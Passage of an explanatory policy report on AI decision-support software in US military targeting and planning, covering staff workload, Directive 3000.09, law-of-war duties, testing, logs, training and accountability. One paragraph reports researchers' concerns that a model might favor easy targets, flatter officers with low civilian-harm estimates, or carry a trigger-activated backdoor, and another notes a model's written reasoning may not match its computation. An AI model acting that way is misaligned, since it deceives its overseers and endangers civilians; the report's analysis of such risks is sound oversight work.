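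Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. He doesn't know whether armies that hate their enemy would destroy much less without such software, or would work their staffs to the limit. As a remedy, he and Shany consider presuming a software-assisted strike illegal when the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He sees problems with both. An enemy who knows the number can put more civilians around its forces, and somebody has to define "high-value".

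CSIS argues that MSS can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour, partly because analysts can check the software's labels inside the same program. CSET expects similar gains in supply and air planning, with fewer people and no loss of human judgement. Shereshevsky also accepts that AI might help forces tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. These are reasonable expectations of what the tools could do, but neither CSIS nor CSET supports them by comparing error rates in real operations before and after forces adopted the software.

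Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm and therefore don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing tasks can make that kind of error faster. A simple but useful feature could compare every site on a list with maps of schools and hospitals, and flag any record that nobody had confirmed for a year. If it flagged 50 sites out of 1,000, spending half an hour on each would take 25 hours, about the same as keeping one extra person on duty around the clock for a day.

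### Who spends the saved time

Drew Cukor's impression was that analysts once spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis, or 18 minutes of a ten-hour job, and the rest gathering data. If software took over the gathering, it would free the other 9 hours and 42 minutes.

| Use of the ten hours | Targets examined | Analysis per target |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 1 | 18 minutes |
| All saved time goes to checking | 1 | 10 hours |
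| The saved time is divided | 10 | 1 hour |
| All saved time goes to output | 33 | 18 minutes |
| Output rises further | 100 | 6 minutes |

In the third row, the analyst examines ten times as many targets and gives each one more than three times as much thought. Defenders of speed are therefore right that a force can increase both the number of targets examined and the thought given to each. In the last row, the software and analyst are the same, but the thinking time has fallen by two-thirds.

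A headquarters can also use up the saving by cutting staff. In the queue formula, software that halves s halves the load, but doubling λ or halving k restores the original load. If 20 people now do the work of 2,000, as claimed, the force could use the entire saving to reduce k. A small team can be adequate in an exercise and still have nobody to spare for a second look when the number of cases jumps.

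The person doing the checking seldom makes this choice. A commander sets how many targets the force should strike each day, and political leaders decide how quickly they want results. Officials far from the headquarters decide how many analysts and civilian-harm specialists it employs, and buyers decide which features to pay for. If Bloomberg's account is right, the people who cut the civilian-harm staff reduced the checking at Minab before the war began.

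What superiors praise also affects how carefully staff check targets. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that the systems mainly served to generate as many valuable targets as possible. A staff that reports the number of targets struck can easily show that the software works. It can't report a school that the force didn't hit in the same way, because a reviewer who takes a doubtful site off the list only lowers the total. Marijan warns that under these conditions human judgement risks becoming a procedure that people complete without really considering the case.

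In the airfield case, the software saves nineteen minutes, which the commander could use to telephone the coast and ask about the fuel. A higher headquarters might instead give the commander three more airbases to manage. The commander would then have about five minutes for each and would probably not question the fuel figure.

Checking the results of an operation takes time from the same people who prepare the next day's targets. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody assesses the results, because without assessment a force can't learn whether its tools are making things better or worse. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day. At half an hour each, assessing them would take 170 hours of work a day, or about seven people on duty around the clock. If those people are busy preparing the next day's list, a wrong label stays in the records and the software can recommend another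 site based on it.

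## Rules, testing and training meant to keep human judgement real

An officer who fails to catch a wrong label may break the law of war or violate an order, but hardly any American rules cover the software that supplied the label. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy covers weapons, so it doesn't apply to programs that only suggest targets or rank courses of action.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

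The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Department of War's list of the main requirements. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this requires a person to assess the situation and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The weapon may then operate by itself, without manual control or a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from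 2012 without clarifying it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), testing must show that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that trained operators find the controls "readily understandable". Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year. While the update was pending, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for tighter definitions within the existing policy. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

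### Whether decision support falls through a gap

Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argue that the directive leaves out the systems that now matter most. They think officials assumed that a decision aid preserves human judgement because a person still authorises the use of force. But the software has already arranged the options before that person sees them.

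They also list faults that a person signing off on a decision wouldn't catch. A model might learn to favor low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. It might give officers the answers they want, such as a low estimate of civilian harm when an accurate one would complicate the mission. An enemy might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and misbehaves when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have observed such faults in experiments with advanced models, which makes them plausible in military software but doesn't show how common they are there.

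The opposing view is that existing rules already cover decision aids because they cover the people who use them. On this view, the Pentagon needs no separate directive for bad advice from a computer, just as it needs none for bad advice from a staff officer. Before a planned American strike, the staff normally validates the target, checks the no-strike list, estimates civilian harm and takes legal advice, and a commander with the right level of authority approves it. No step exempts advice from a computer. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* sets out the American position that accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve a system. That position concerns weapons, but it fits advice even better, because a person acts after receiving the advice.

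The opposing view correctly identifies who has duties, but it is less convincing about whether those people can carry them out. A procedure can require a commander to verify a target without ensuring that anybody tested the software or that the screen shows the age of a record. Bloomberg reported that the specialists who should have assessed the harm to civilians from the Minab strike never reviewed the site. Colleagues also learn to distrust a major who writes bad memos, but a program may have thousands of users who have never discussed its faults with one another.

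The directive also treats similar functions differently depending on where they run. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank selected targets. The same ranking program could therefore need testing under the directive as part of a missile launcher, but not as part of a headquarters' planning software.

Extending the directive to cover decision aids might change little on its own. If a weapon can meet the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" without a human in the loop, a commander who approves a list after ten seconds would easily meet it too. Applying the directive's requirements for realistic testing and understandable controls to decision aids would do more.

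CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The rules would then cover targeting software but not a program that assigns aircraft to airfields. MSS handles both targeting and logistics, so such a rule would have to apply to each function rather than the whole product.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a person to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting. For 1,000 targets a day, with three stages and a ten-minute review at each, that would require 21 people working at all times. If a force adopts the rule without that many reviewers, they will approve the same number of targets but spend less time on each.

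O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June 2026, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans. The provision is not binding unless both chambers of Congress pass the bill and the president signs it.

### What the law of attack asks of a commander

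The law of war applies to anyone who plans or decides on an attack, whatever tools they use. Its main duties appear in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of these duties as binding customary law.

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. A building's use can change in a week, so a database label is evidence only of its past use. Since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, and an officer who approves a site as a target solely because the software listed it reverses that presumption.

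*Proportionality*, the ban on attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, calls for a person's judgement. Software can estimate the harm, but no formula converts lives into military advantage, and the same estimate can describe very different risks. Suppose a screen shows "expected civilian deaths: 2" beside a warehouse full of rockets. That figure is an average, so it could mean that two guards live there, or that there is a 90 percent chance that nobody is inside and a 10 percent chance that twenty people are sheltering there.

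The difference matters for the third duty, *precaution*, which requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be protected. The commander should watch the warehouse before striking if a drone is available, the rockets aren't about to move, and half an hour of video would show whether anybody is sheltering inside. Commanders can easily overlook that duty when the menu offers three ways to strike but no option to observe the target first.

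Commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, so a mistake made honestly and with care is not a violation. Good software raises that standard by making more checks feasible. A commander can hardly argue that nobody could have looked at a recent satellite image that opens with one click. Lack of time is harder to assess as an excuse. A check may be impossible during a missile attack, but a headquarters that sets itself a quota of 1,000 targets has created its own time pressure.

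These duties have little bearing on many courses of action. For example, no treaty sets out how to divide eighteen relief aircraft among three airfields. In such cases, protection comes from safety rules, the commander's orders and the habits of the staff.

### International commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than fifty countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Governments that endorse it pledge to have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, test systems throughout their working lives, and train people to understand the software's limits and resist automation bias.

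That describes the problem of decision support better than Directive 3000.09 does. But the declaration isn't legally binding and includes no inspections, so an outsider can't tell whether a country that signed it trains its officers any differently.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding limits on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those that target people, but it hasn't asked for a ban on decision aids. It says these tools should support human judgement without replacing it, and that the people who plan an attack must make the legal assessments themselves. It has also warned that forces may need to slow a decision down at some points so that people can do this. Its advice deals with tempo more directly than any of the other documents, but no army has to follow it.

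### The Pentagon's directives of 2026

Pentagon policy in 2026 has mostly pushed for speed. In a memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to make the department an "AI-first" force. He named seven leading projects, including Agent Network, and gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to choose at least three more, according to GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI*. He also gave the department's AI office authority to open up data that units had kept to themselves, as CSET notes. That could help judgement, since planners who can see pilots' qualifications don't have to guess at them.

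Deputy secretary Steve Feinberg issued the March directive that made MSS permanent. It sets AI-enabled decision-making as "the cornerstone" for CJADC2 (CSET, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). Permanent programmes normally get their own budget and formal plans for testing and training, which experiments can go without. If those plans are good, the directive may do more for human judgement than its wording about speed suggests.

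Trump's June memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Its accountability section holds commanders responsible for respecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties. The public text doesn't state who is responsible for a mistaken target or how long a review should last, though a classified annex may.

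The same memorandum requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable a system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement followed a dispute over the January memorandum, which required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

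Those two safeguards didn't stop a commander from using a model to suggest targets or COAs for approval, and MSS reportedly used Anthropic's Claude. The dispute therefore has little direct bearing on decision aids, but the contract rule has more. It protects a headquarters from losing its planning tool mid-operation and keeps decisions about force within the chain of command, but it also removes one of the few outside checks on those decisions.

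The Pentagon's oversight of AI has lagged. The Government Accountability Office found in October 2026 that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts and that its working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

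The auditors also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, four said their system's requirements didn't match the department's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that most of the ten had taken at least first steps and that some projects were at an early stage. The sample is also too small to represent more than 300 projects. The vacancies are a clearer problem, because the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill them.

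### Testing people and software together

Testing the software alone can miss important failures that appear only when people use it. In the British experiment with the site-protection game, the assistant's advice was mostly credible, yet people investigated fewer threats when they had it. This is good evidence that testing people and software together finds problems, although nobody has shown that armed forces fix the problems such tests find.

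Trump's memorandum ordered standard methods for testing and evaluating AI by 3 October 2026, and Congress has created a Pentagon team to write a framework for assessing AI models. A model assessment can cover accuracy and security, but to learn whether commanders notice a bad plan, evaluators also need to test real crews using the actual display under time pressure.

Test results also go out of date. If developers release a new version every 90 days, as they did during the early MSS exercises, a unit that tests itself once a year spends about nine months using versions it was never tested on. This is one reason CSET recommends recertifying units regularly. It also recommends sending their performance figures to the people who build and evaluate the software.

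Planted errors can be used to measure how many crews approve a bad plan, and also to estimate how many genuine errors get through. Suppose an exercise director hides 20 errors in the software's plans, and the staff catches 12 of them along with nine genuine errors. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, the staff caught 60 percent of each, so the plans contained about 9 / 0.6 = 15 genuine errors and the staff missed six. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. Planted errors also tend to be more obvious than real ones, so six is probably too low.

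Planting errors may keep reviewers alert, too. Airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage partly for this purpose. In a 2005 laboratory study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images that resembled luggage scans missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. There are no comparable public figures for staffs reviewing COAs.

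An error planted in a real operation could kill someone if nobody removed it, so the method belongs in exercises, where it can also test for omissions.

### Logs and incident reports

A log can show what the commander saw. It should contain the software version, the options on the screen and their order, the options the software dropped, the records the commander opened before approving, and any provisional choice.

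The *Vincennes* case shows how useful logs are. Without the ship's recordings, investigators relying on memory might have blamed the radar for the false report that the airliner was descending. The recordings came too late to help the passengers, but logs can help prevent the next mistake. They can also distort behaviour, because an officer who knows that inspectors look for reviews shorter than a minute can leave the file open without reading it.

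Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want logs to preserve a model's written reasoning. That would help an investigator find a false assumption, but the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. They acknowledge this when they suggest requiring suppliers to declare any limits on how far people can interpret a model.

Incident reports are meant to prevent mistakes that recur because the first unit to encounter them told nobody. CSET wants units to record both software flaws and users' mistakes. Trump's memorandum defines AI incident response more narrowly, as dealing with degraded performance or lost data, including malfunctions and attacks. Under that definition, an officer who trusts a day-old fuel figure hasn't had an AI incident, because the software displayed the record as it was stored.

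The most encouraging precedent comes from civil aviation, where American pilots have been able since 1976 to report their own errors confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, radar and training also improved, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed. Reports may be rarer in military planning, where a poor choice seldom causes a crash.

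CSET proposes that each unit have a responsible-AI officer who collects these reports, passes on warnings and teaches colleagues, much as a safety officer does. The role is meant to narrow the gap between rules written in Washington and what staff do on a night shift in a headquarters. Nobody yet knows whether it would work, and success would depend heavily on the officer's rank. A captain whose next promotion depends on the commander may not want to report that the commander approves plans without reading them. The officer would also have few experts to call, because the central office has three people.

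### Courses, and practice without the software

In March 2026, the Army was developing an eight-hour, hands-on course for MSS operators. The course was part of a larger plan that also adds MSS to the courses for majors and future commanders (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). The official in charge of the plan said the Army was fielding the system so fast that it had to deliver training as quickly as possible.

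Eight hours is enough to learn the controls and practise a few cases. It is much less clear that soldiers can learn in a day when to distrust the system's recommendations, and the Army has published no results. CSET wants operators involved in lethal operations to pass examinations suited to their role before they use such a system. Those examinations could test this skill by including some wrong recommendations. The West Point findings suggest caution about what training achieves, since the cadets followed less bad advice than civilians but were not clearly better at accepting good advice.

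Another planned course, for people who build their own tools in MSS with little code, may matter just as much. It could teach them to show the age of each record by default and to try a new screen on a colleague first.

Practice without the software is meant to prevent the loss of skill. The best recent evidence comes from medicine. A 2025 study in Poland followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced an AI aid for finding growths during colonoscopy. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of examinations before the aid was introduced, and in 22 percent of those they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

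Research on airline pilots suggests that people who rely on automation lose thinking skills before manual ones. In a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, pilots used to automation could still fly fairly well by hand, but many struggled to keep track of their position and work out the next step. The equivalent in a planning staff would be officers who can still format an order but no longer notice that the whole plan depends on one road.

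A staff could plan one problem a month by hand and then compare its courses of action with the software's. The staff would keep up its skills, learn what the software tends to leave out, and be ready to work without it when jamming cuts the connection. Nobody has published a test of how much practice is enough. Commanders who bought the software to save time will be tempted to cancel these sessions first.

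### Who answers for a bad decision

Suppose the commander approves the top-ranked plan and two aircraft break their landing gear on the cracked coastal runway. If the screen showed that nobody had inspected the runway and there were three hours of fuel left, most of the blame belongs to the commander. The commander bears less of it if an engineer on the staff knew about the crack and didn't enter it. If the software displayed "runway intact, 95%" from a classifier that had never been trained on earthquake damage, the developer and the officials who accepted the product share the responsibility. And if a higher headquarters had given the commander four airbases and five minutes for each, it had already made it likely that the commander would approve a plan without checking it.

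All of these can be true at once, but the military tends to discipline the person closest to the mistake, as when an Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot battalion's tactical director.

The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower than its name suggests. It makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It doesn't cover software errors, because software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. For their own decisions, commanders are generally guilty of a war crime only if they acted with intent or knowledge or, in some courts, recklessly. A careless approval may be dereliction of duty under military law, and a reasonable mistake may be no offence. The state is still responsible under international law for unlawful acts by its forces, even when no individual is guilty.

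Developers are better protected from liability. Since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, an American contractor can usually avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. That rule is easier to apply to a fixed part, such as a helicopter door, than to software that changes every few months and lets users design their own screens, because it may be unclear which version of the software the government approved.

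Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that relies on AI to suggest targets. That would stop people from blaming one another. But the named person's main role could become taking the blame, particularly if they can't slow the pace, see the source records or reject the software.

The remedy is to also name the people responsible for earlier decisions, including those who accepted the software, chose its default weights and set the daily number of cases. If a headquarters required 1,000 reviews a day from three reviewers, an officer would then have to sign a statement that each review would last four minutes and 19 seconds.
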